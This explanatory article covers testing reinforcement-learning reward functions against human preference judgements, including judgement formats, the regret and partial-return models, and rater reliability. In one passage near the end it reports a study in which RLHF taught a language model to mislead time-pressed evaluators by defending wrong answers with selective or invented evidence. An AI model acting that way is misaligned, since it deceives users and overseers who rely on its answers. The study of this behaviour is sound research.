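# Using Human Preference Judgements to Evaluate and Compare Reward Functions

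## Reward functions and the orderings of behaviour they imply

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying things out and receiving numerical rewards. The reward function is the rule that produces these rewards. The designer uses it to specify everything the agent should pursue, such as reaching a destination, landing a spacecraft or answering a question helpfully. Good reward functions are hard to write, and a learning algorithm will optimise a bad one just as readily. Engineers can check a reward function against human preference judgements. A person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, and an engineer then sees whether the reward function gives that one the higher score. Enough such comparisons can show where a reward function departs from what people want, and which of several candidates departs least.

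### Rewards, returns and discounting

At each step in reinforcement learning, the agent is in some situation (a *state*), takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, which may involve chance. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of the agent's states and actions, such as one drive by a self-driving car. For a language model, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply.

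The agent learns to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards usually counting for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards. At γ = 0.5, each reward counts half as much as it would have one step earlier. The same policy can produce different trajectories, so learning algorithms are designed to maximise the *expected* return, which is the average over the trajectories the policy might produce.

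Engineers write *designed* reward functions, typically as weighted sums of measured features such as progress, speed and collisions. A *reward model* is a reward function learned from data, usually human comparisons. A *rubric reward* comes from a model that checks a response against a written list of weighted criteria. All three produce numbers for a learning algorithm to maximise, so the same questions apply to each.

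Intuition tends to fail at summing rewards. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox adds up the rewards for two drives. One car earns +1 for progress at each of four steps, then −1 for crashing at the fifth. The other stays parked and earns 0 throughout. Each reward looks sensible on its own, since progress is good and crashing is bad, but the totals are 3 and 0, so the drive that ends in a crash scores higher.

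A reward function gives a definite ranking of behaviour only once the discount factor is fixed. Suppose the engineer raises the crash penalty to 10. Without discounting, the crashing drive now totals −6 and correctly ranks below staying parked. With γ = 0.5, discounting shrinks the penalty for the late crash to 0.625, so the drive totals 1.25 and again ranks above staying parked.

### Ranking trajectories and gambles

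Once both are fixed, every trajectory has a return, and the returns rank the trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) states that, for trajectories with the same starting point, A ranks at least as high as B exactly when A's return is at least as large as B's. When chance is involved, the ranking is over probability distributions on trajectories and uses expected return.

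In one example, a car that arrives safely gets a return of 10, a car that stays parked gets 0, and a car that crashes gets −50. Few people would dispute this order. But a policy that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The reward function therefore ranks this policy above staying parked, though most people would probably rank it below.

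Comparing the three plain drives could not reveal this fault. Changing the −50 to −100 leaves their order the same but lowers the gamble's expected return to −1, below that of staying parked. Comparing outcomes that are certain tests only which return is larger, while comparing gambles also tests how much larger it is. This matters because almost any real policy is a gamble. With the original −50, the reward function ranks driving above staying parked as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash.

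Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change how a reward function ranks behaviours. Two reward functions with quite different values can therefore imply the same ordering, which is a good reason to compare their orderings with people's rather than debate the reward values.

Can a reward function match any ordering a person might hold? No, and the exact conditions are known. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences over gambles on whole histories and prove that a step-by-step reward with a discount factor (which may vary from step to step) can reproduce them if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational choice:

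- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into both gambles, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: for any middling outcome, some mixture of a better and a worse one is exactly as good.

The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories scale the difference in their values by a factor that depends only on that step.

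People can reasonably violate these axioms. Someone who cannot weigh justice against mercy violates completeness. A passenger who would give up far more to keep the risk of a crash from rising from 0% to 1% than from 10% to 11% violates independence, because both increases reduce expected return by the same amount. If only the time axiom fails, a reward function can still represent the ordering, but it may have to depend on the entire history, which may be more than any practical agent can remember. Adjusting a reward function's weights therefore will not always make it match a person's preferences.

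### Reward alignment and agreement rate

*Reward alignment* is the extent to which a reward function's ordering matches that of the people it is meant to serve. The word "aligned" also has stricter uses. For Knox, a perfectly aligned reward function reproduces a person's ordering over all gambles on outcomes. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, call a reward function human-aligned when it adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, require only that it agree with every comparison in a particular dataset. An engineer can check this last condition, but a reward function can meet it and still be wrong about every pair that nobody labelled.

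The simplest measure of alignment is the *agreement rate*, the share of compared pairs in which the reward function and the person rank the same item higher. (The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, refines this measure to allow for ties.) The three plain drives make three pairs, and the reward function agrees with a cautious person on all of them, a rate of 100%. Adding the gamble makes six pairs with one disagreement, so the rate drops to 83% even though neither the reward function nor the person has changed.

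### Testing a reward function and training on it

Researchers can also use the same comparisons to train a reward function. In the usual method, a program adjusts a reward model until the trajectories people preferred tend to have the higher predicted returns. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, distinguish this from evaluation, which uses the comparisons to test an existing reward function. A learned reward model can be tested this way too, but only on comparisons that were not in its training data.

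Judging a trained policy is different again, because how well the agent behaves depends on the learning algorithm, the length of training and luck as well as on the reward. Yet in practice most people test a reward function by training an agent and watching it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. Researchers behind eight driving papers described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all reported the same approach.

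One objection to testing reward functions by training policies on them is that training is resource-intensive. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned robot policies on learned rewards, and a single training run took 5,040 attempts at the task. The check they propose running beforehand took between 120 and 512 attempts. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) doesn't use policy training as a test, because training any policy in its environments takes substantial resources and finding the best one is intractable.

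The other objection would hold even if computing were free. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that the method can reject a good reward function because the algorithm fails to optimise it, and can also accept a bad one. Suppose a user ranks three states A > B > C and the reward function ranks them A > C > B. The agent goes to A, which satisfies the user, but if A becomes unreachable it goes to C, the user's last choice. Asking the user to compare B with C would have revealed the error before any training.

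Booth and colleagues studied a small grid world in which an agent must drink before it can eat, and scores a point for every step it spends not hungry. They took 107 reward functions that experts had written for the task, all of which encoded the right behaviour in at least the easier layouts, and trained agents on each with four standard algorithms. The algorithms hardly agreed on which reward functions were best, although a fair test would have produced rough agreement. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the six pairs of algorithms scored between −0.08 and 0.25. One reward function averaged 232,055 points over training with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When they repeated that comparison thirty times, the gap shrank, but the averages were still near 139,000 and 15,000, so an engineer using A2C would have rejected a reward function that worked well with DDQN.

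Changing only the learning rate, which has nothing to do with what the designer wants, left the rankings of 5,196 reward functions almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11). This result comes from one toy problem, and the scores count everything earned during training, so they penalise slow learning as well as bad final behaviour. Even so, designers who tune a reward until the agent looks right are partly tuning it to their algorithm.

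Training has one advantage over any fixed set of comparisons, because the learning algorithm moves towards whatever scores well, including behaviour that nobody thought to record.

### The inference from agreement to values

Every method that tests a reward function against human judgements relies on the inference that if the function agrees with people on the cases shown, it matches their values. This inference needs four premises.

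1. The judgements are repeatable. Asked again, people would give the same answers.
2. The judgements express values. People choose what they care about, rather than what happens to catch the eye in a short clip.
3. The cases cover what matters.
4. Agreement on those cases survives optimisation. It still holds for the behaviour that appears once an agent has trained on the reward.

Inconsistent human judgements limit how closely any reward function can match them. If a person's answers flip at random one time in ten, even a perfect reward function will agree with them only about 90% of the time. The error rate also depends on the pair of trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues observe that an evaluator may easily tell apart two very different trajectories but struggle with two similar ones. Yet an engineer often needs comparisons of similar trajectories to choose between two decent reward functions.

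Even perfectly repeatable judgements can reveal little about a person's values. Muslimani and colleagues warn that if stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes, an alignment score could misdirect the whole design process. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions a more basic assumption, shared by the common methods of learning from people, that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. The axioms above show how strong that assumption is.

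Coverage can be poor even when overall accuracy is high. Luo and colleagues studied Robometer, a reward model that scores a robot's attempts from camera images, on the task of opening the middle one of several drawers. Their labels came from the simulator rather than from people, but accuracy is calculated the same way. Given one successful attempt and one failed one, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, little better than chance. The average was much higher because most failed attempts came nowhere near opening any drawer, which made them easy to tell apart from successes.

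This gap mattered once the robot was trained on Robometer's scores. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but its rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and barely changed the rate of wrong-drawer openings. Better coverage would have helped here, but how well agreement before training predicts good behaviour afterwards has to be tested by experiment. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which studies a racing game, treats the link as an intuition without a theoretical proof. In its tests, the set of preferences had to be large enough before agreement with it reliably predicted which trained agents would be preferred, and its main experiments had collected at most forty preferences.

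## Ways of asking people to judge behaviour

To test a reward function against people's judgements, engineers have to decide what to show them and what to ask. Engineers usually ask which of two trajectories is better, but they can also ask people to rank several, rate them one at a time, or choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. The format determines what an answer can show about the reward function.

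### Choosing between two trajectories

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used people's choices between pairs of short trajectories to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Their way of asking closely followed one that Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli published in 2012. Contractors read a short description of the task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips. For each pair they chose left, right, "tie" or "can't tell", usually within three to five seconds. The program counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded every "can't tell".

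If a person picks A over B, A should have the higher return. People make mistakes, though, so researchers usually treat the answer as a matter of probability. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of picking A depends on the difference between the two returns:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G_A − G_B))

Equal returns give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Under this formula, people almost never make mistakes when the gap is large. In practice they sometimes press the wrong key, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

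A single choice does not show how strong a preference is. A passenger who slightly prefers the smoother of two drives gives the same answer as one who is avoiding a crash. It also does not show whether either option is good, since nobody can answer "A is better, but they're both bad". Repeated answers recover some of the strength, provided that people disagree more often about close pairs. Another method is to offer graded answers, from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B". According to Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, these have outperformed plain choices. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) instead uses the time a person takes to choose as a second signal, which requires no extra effort from that person.

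### Ranking several trajectories

In a full ranking, the person puts a set of trajectories in order. The order implies an answer for every pair, so ranking ten trajectories settles 45 comparisons. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), which compared ways of rating items, found that asking about every pair separately took participants longer than the alternatives, though they liked the resulting ranking best. A sorting procedure that uses earlier answers to choose each question needs only about N log N comparisons for N items.

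Sorting saves time by assuming transitivity. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, they aren't asked to compare A and C, so the result cannot reveal cyclic preferences. A ranking also doesn't show how large the differences are, because first and second place may be almost equal while third is far behind. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient proposed by Muslimani and colleagues accepts partial rankings as well as full ones, so people need not rank everything.

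Judging trajectories in groups can be faster than judging them in pairs. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested both methods with ten experts. With the group interface, the experts gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time and had a slightly lower error rate (10.8% against 12.8%), and seven of the ten sessions produced a better policy. In simulations with a fixed number of preferences, group comparisons did not produce higher rewards than pairwise ones, so the advantage seems to be speed.

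### Rating one trajectory at a time

A rater watches a single trajectory and rates it on a scale, such as "very bad" to "very good". The rating implies that the trajectory's return lies between two thresholds. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) learns these thresholds from the data and lets the gaps between them vary, since people rarely space their categories evenly.

Unlike a choice between trajectories, a rating can show that all of them are bad. But it cannot show which of two trajectories in the same category is better, and one person's "good" may be another's "okay". Kharyal and colleagues let eight participants decide how many categories to use, and the participants' choices ranged from 4 to 12. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a simulated running robot learned better when a member of the research team rated it using three to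 seven categories than when they used two or eight.

White and colleagues also tested ratings against pairwise comparisons. Twenty people spent half an hour on each format and averaged 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Each comparison involves two clips, so people judged more clips a minute when comparing (17.4) than when rating (14.03).

Watching 100 different clips yields either 100 ratings or 50 comparisons. Raters in this study had only two categories, so a rating and a comparison were each a choice between two options. If 50 clips are rated good and 50 bad, the ratings imply an order for 2,500 pairs, whereas 50 separate comparisons order only 50 pairs. The ratings don't order clips within the same category. Agents trained on ratings did as well as or better than those trained on comparisons, and participants found comparing more demanding.

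Kharyal and colleagues gave the rating and comparison methods the same number of questions, so the comparison methods used twice as many trajectories. Their rating method still matched or beat three comparison methods on six simulated tasks, where a program answered every question using the task's own reward function. The eight human participants were less consistent and often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns.

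Other evidence favours pairwise comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, participants finished each page about six seconds faster with pairs, and the two formats led to similar conclusions. Ratings seem better for quickly sorting good behaviour from bad, but pairs suit choosing between two decent reward functions, because these tend to disagree about trajectories that a rater would put in the same category.

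### Choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble

Here the person reads descriptions of two options, such as "the car stays parked" and "the car makes the trip, with a 5% chance of a crash", and picks the better one. Their answer shows which option should have the higher expected return, so it tests the size of the rewards and not just their order, as in the example of the crash penalty of 50 or 100.

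*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which ranking outcomes doesn't show which action is better on average. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risky action is better on average if the prize is worth 11 and worse if it is worth 9, but a person who never errs ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases.

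One answer about a gamble gives only a bound on how much a person values the outcomes. Refusing a 5% risk of a crash implies that the person considers crashing more than 19 times as bad as arriving is good, but doesn't show how much more. The answer may also reflect a poor grasp of small probabilities. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) points out that a probability distribution over long trajectories holds far too much for a person to take in. People can't watch a gamble either, so in practice these questions have to use a few described outcomes.

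People can also demonstrate a task or stop an agent that is doing badly. A demonstration gives information mainly about the path it follows, and a stop shows that behaviour was unacceptable without showing what would have been better. Baur and colleagues simulated comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and stops, and found that no format was best on every task. Comparisons performed only modestly alone but helped considerably when combined with the other formats.

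### Short segments and whole trajectories

Christiano and colleagues showed people short clips instead of whole trajectories to save time. Longer clips were more useful than shorter ones, but less useful per frame. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was happening, while past a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers chose the shortest length past that point, about a second and a half. The agent trained with human feedback on the Atari game Qbert never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game were hard to follow.

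Judging whole trajectories creates a *credit assignment* problem. If a person rejects a ten-minute drive because of one swerve, their answer does not identify the swerve as the reason. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that shorter segments avoid this problem. The problem mainly affects learning a reward function, since someone testing an existing one only needs to compare the trajectories' total rewards.

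One drawback of segments is that they can end before the consequences of the behaviour occur. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash, so the car receives no penalty. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape and loses points for it. The first clip has the higher total, yet most people would surely prefer the second.

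### Partial return and regret

What a person's choice between segments implies therefore depends on what the person was judging. The usual assumption is *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside the segment. Knox and colleagues propose *regret*, which measures how far the segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable effects,

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

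where V is the return that the best policy would earn from that situation onwards. Perfect behaviour has zero regret, and anything worse has more.

Suppose a delivery robot is five steps from its goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a single coin one step behind the robot gives a reward of +1. In segment A, the robot takes two steps towards the goal. In segment B, it takes two steps away from the goal and picks up the coin on the first.

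| | Partial return | Best return afterwards | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: towards the goal | −2 | −3 | −5 | 0 |
| B: away, with the coin | −1 | −7 | −8 | 3 |

The partial return model predicts that a person will pick B 73% of the time, because B has the higher partial return. The regret model predicts that they will pick A 95% of the time, because A has the lower regret.

Suppose this reward function describes exactly what the person wants. If they judge by regret, they choose A. An engineer who adds up the rewards in each clip finds that B scores higher and counts this as a disagreement, so a correct reward function looks wrong. To remove the disagreement, the engineer would have to give the coin a negative value, and the robot would then learn to avoid coins.

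The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equal-length clips by the same amount, so the reward function agrees with people exactly as often as before. But the robot now earns 1 for each ordinary step instead of losing 1, so it does best by never reaching its goal. Comparing whole trajectories of different lengths would reveal the problem.

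Knox and colleagues turn these observations into a result about *identifiability*, which is whether unlimited answers contain enough information to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They prove that answers based on regret do. Only perfect behaviour has zero regret, so the top-ranked segments reveal the best actions in every situation. Answers based on partial return can fail in three ways:

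- If people never make errors, their answers may not reveal how large the rewards are, as with the prizes of 9 and 11.
- If trajectories can vary in length, adding a constant to every reward may change the best policy without changing any answer.
- If each segment is a single step, the answers reveal nothing about the discount factor.

The proof for regret assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is a strong assumption for difficult tasks.

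To find out what people do, the same researchers taught volunteers the rules of a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with the rewards expressed in dollars. After removing those who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They scored each model by its average log loss, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, which means the models typically assigned probabilities of about 54% and 57% to the answer a person chose. Regret describes the answers better, but it leaves most of the variation in individual answers unexplained. Regret also helped learning when data were scarce, but with enough data both models led to near-optimal policies.

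The wording of the question may affect whether people judge by partial return or by regret. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked some people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Compared with a neutral question, the first wording moved answers slightly towards partial return. The second had no significant effect in the same game, perhaps because untrained people already lean towards regret. Each group had only nine people. Teaching people to calculate either quantity had a clearer effect, though people taught to use regret did not continue to do so in a new game.

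People may judge a clip by what they expect to happen after it, even when told not to. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." In the racing game Enduro, where the aim was to pass other cars, people still tended to reward any progress towards passing one.

*SP3O* (2026) notes that most work still assumes partial return. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to show people trajectories that start in the same place and run to the end. If the effects of actions are also predictable, the two models then make the same predictions. With shorter clips, an engineer can add an estimate of the return still to come.

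People may judge a segment of behaviour by what they expect to happen after it, even when that expectation is wrong. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly but wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of the grid reappears on the right. The person therefore prefers a path that leads to a dead end. An algorithm that assumes the person understands the grid will infer that there is something valuable at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead add the person's own expectation, right or wrong, to the partial return, and infer this expectation and the reward function together. They prove that this separates the person's goals from their beliefs if a reward function can express the person's preferences and the person judges each segment by the future they imagine following it.

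When people disagree with a reward function, the reason can be hard to interpret. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot clips with each clip's return displayed above it. For some pairs, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy. They may have expected clumsy movement to end badly, or they may have cared about grace, which the reward function left out. The reward function needs fixing only in the second case.

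### Choosing which trajectories to show

The source of the trajectories limits what people's judgements can reveal. Knox and colleagues generated segments for their simulations by picking a starting point and three actions at random. Random behaviour is varied but seldom skilful. Christiano and colleagues began with clips of an untrained agent and kept drawing new ones as it improved. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent sometimes learned only part of the task. In the table-tennis game Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies.

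A set of similar trajectories can make almost any reward function look good. If no car in the set brakes hard, people's choices cannot show whether the penalty for hard braking is right. The set needs successes, obvious failures and also near misses, like the wrong drawers that Robometer failed to penalise.

Kharyal and colleagues aimed for variety by taking some of the agent's recent trajectories from those with high predicted returns and the rest from those with lower predicted returns. From each, they took either a random segment or the one with the highest predicted return. Their tests suggest the benefit for training was small, since in two of three tasks the agent did about as well without this sampling or their schedule of more frequent early questions. Diversity probably matters more for evaluation, where no later round of training will reveal a missing kind of behaviour.

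*Active selection* picks the pairs whose answers should be most informative. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers collected so far. They then drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. Suppose the models put the chance that people prefer behaviour A at 90%, 50% and 10% for one pair, and at 50% each for another. The average is 50% for both pairs, but an answer about the first will count against at least one model, while the behaviours in the second may be equally good. The method is rough, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

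The same idea works for choosing between reward functions that already exist. If two candidates agree on 90 of 100 pairs, only the other ten can show which is better, so those are the ones to ask about. Because these pairs are not typical, the results will not show how often either candidate agrees with people overall. This method also never selects pairs on which both candidates make the same mistake, so it is worth including some random pairs as well.

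## How reliable human judgements of behaviour are

An engineer who tests a reward function against people's choices treats those choices as the standard, but they are imperfect. The same person may prefer one drive on Monday and the other on Thursday (poor retest reliability). Two people may each be consistent and still disagree with each other (poor inter-rater agreement). A whole group may also consistently choose the reply that sounds most confident when the engineer wanted to know which was most accurate (poor validity). Good results on one do not guarantee good results on another.

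### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is easy to misread, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Two people who each flip a coin between left and right will match on about half the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. When two answers are equally common, raw agreement of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5.

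Two annotators are much more likely to agree by chance when nearly all their judgements are the same. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots use a person's stated preferences, two annotators checked test material and accepted almost all of it. On one set of judgements they agreed 97.75% of the time, but two people who accept that often would agree 97.77% of the time by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.01. Their agreement therefore does not show that they could spot the rare bad item.

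Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing answers, and on a rating scale it can treat 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. For numerical ratings, researchers often report an *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the items rather than the raters.

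Correcting for chance agreement can change how judgement formats compare. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five annotators judged AI-generated videos. Raw agreement was 77.3% when they passed or failed one video at a time and 54.7% when they compared two. Kappa, in a version for several raters, was 0.49 for pass/fail and 0.35 for comparisons, a much smaller gap. These figures imply chance agreement of about 55% for pass/fail and 30% for comparisons. Chance agreement can only fall below 50% if there are more than two possible answers, so some of the extra disagreement in comparisons came from having more answers to choose from.

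### Giving the same answer twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot replies to one of their own past questions. One reply drew on stored facts about the person and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences.

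The samples are small, so the difference between strong and slight preferences could be luck. With 29 comparisons, the true rate for slight preferences could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. The measure is also strict, because someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as no longer preferring the same reply.

A self-agreement of 68% implies that 20% of the answers are wrong, not 32%, if a person has a settled preference and each answer independently misreports it with probability e. Two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². This equals 68% when e is 20%. The same calculation gives an error rate of about 15% for the strong preferences and 29% for the slight ones.

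Retesting can reveal only errors that vary, so a person who misreads the task in the same way both times will look perfectly reliable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two chatbot replies were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the replies in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original, though this is a lenient test. Alpha between annotators was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form, so they were not all applying the same standard, even though each was fairly steady.

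Asking people to judge the same thing twice can help to distinguish carelessness from unusual taste. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of robot behaviour around people, showed every participant the same 20 scenes twice and gave more weight to participants who chose the same robot actions both times. Someone whose choices are unusual but consistent therefore keeps their influence.

### Agreement between people

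Agreement between people varies widely, even on similar tasks. In *TaP* (2025), annotators chose between two chatbot replies or called a tie, and agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, compared with 60–75% in earlier work. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 crowd workers choose between replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. The workers matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The dataset's researchers had agreed with its annotators 63% of the time.

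Crowd workers may also apply a standard differently from the people who wrote it. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers categorised 20 texts from each of 14 research papers. Their agreement with the papers' original coders averaged an alpha of 0.20, while language models reached 0.33. The task was classification, so the result may not apply to preference judgements.

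Published datasets can hide disagreement between annotators. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had three doctoral students label each pair of AI outputs and discarded 15% of the items because the students' preferences conflicted. The resulting test set is cleaner, but a reward function's score on it doesn't measure its performance on the cases where people disagreed.

Experts don't always agree with each other more than non-experts do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used shared criteria to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages. Their intraclass correlations (ICCs), which measure agreement, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40. On one criterion, alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.20, which is worse than chance. The psychiatrists disagreed most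 about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most. In interviews, each described a coherent but different approach to care, so part of the disagreement reflects values rather than error.

Other expert panels look far better, partly because of how researchers report them. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts scored diagnoses and prescriptions, with ICCs between 0.75 and 0.94. These figures describe the average of all five raters, and averaging raises reliability. If one rater has reliability R, the average of k raters has

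kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) reports that clinicians' ratings of answers about diabetes had a reliability of 0.27 for one rater and 0.53 for the average of three. By the same formula, a single expert in the Chinese medicine study would have a reliability of about 0.37 to 0.76, which is higher than the 0.27 for a single diabetes rater but well below 0.94.

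Reliability also depends on what people are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated chatbots' emotional support and reached a kappa of 0.80 on soothing but only 0.40 on endorsement. In the diabetes study, the single-rater ICC was 0.27 across clinicians' and a chatbot's answers combined, but 0.15 for the chatbot's answers alone and 0.05 for the clinicians' alone. Answers from one source are probably more alike, which leaves less real difference for raters to agree on. The same raters can therefore look less reliable on a test set of similar answers than on a varied one.

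The evidence is mixed on whether people agree more when they compare items or when they judge each one separately. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judging aesthetic quality agreed more when they compared pairs than when they gave scores. One annotator used the two ends of the five-point scale for 10% of items and another for 81%. Lian and colleagues found more agreement on pass/fail judgements than on comparisons. This may be because their annotators were checking for fairly definite faults, such as impossible physics or deformed bodies, while a five-point scale for beauty leaves much more room for personal habits.

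### What distorts judgements

**Length and layout.** *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 human choices from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one of two answers had a list-like structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time, but the structured answers may have been better in other ways. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose the exaggerated version (a correlation of −0.12). Lists were an exception, since people's choices were close to those of reward models that strongly favoured lists. People may find it easier to reject padding when they can see the same answer without it, so length could still mislead them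 in ordinary comparisons.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that, in several languages, people rely too much on language models that sound surer than they should. Annotators in the study recognised confidence easily, with a typical annotator's label for how certain an answer sounded matching the agreed label 79–93% of the time, depending on the language. Accuracy is harder to recognise, so people can easily judge it by tone instead.

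People with limited time to check an answer often misjudge it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave 35 people three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right. They could consult a long passage and a language model's argument for one of the answers. Readers without a time limit had already established the correct answers. The timed evaluators were wrong 41–43% of the time, even though they earned twice as much for a correct judgement.

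The researchers then trained the model using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's judgements supplies the reward. The model became barely more accurate, but evaluators' error rate rose to 48% with one reward model and to 58.5%, worse than guessing, with another. The trained model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In a similar test with computer programs and a ten-minute limit, training raised the error rate from 31% to 46%. The researchers didn't vary the time limit within either test, so the results don't show how much extra time would have helped.

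**Interface.** In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025), 31 people each judged 25 pairs of trajectories in which a robot drove past a person. They judged every pair once in virtual reality, once in first-person video and once from above. A person's choices in any two views matched 67–69% of the time. Ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the difference, since people in the three-day retest matched their own choices at about the same rate with no change of interface. The study did not measure this inconsistency directly, because nobody judged a pair twice in the same view. Still, the choices changed in a consistent direction, with people favouring shorter, straighter paths on a flat screen and being more willing in virtual reality to accept a detour that kept the robot away from the person.

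Showing people numbers about the behaviour can also sway their judgements. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed either the partial return or the regret of each clip, without telling people to use it. In groups of about 40, people's choices shifted towards agreeing with whichever number they saw.

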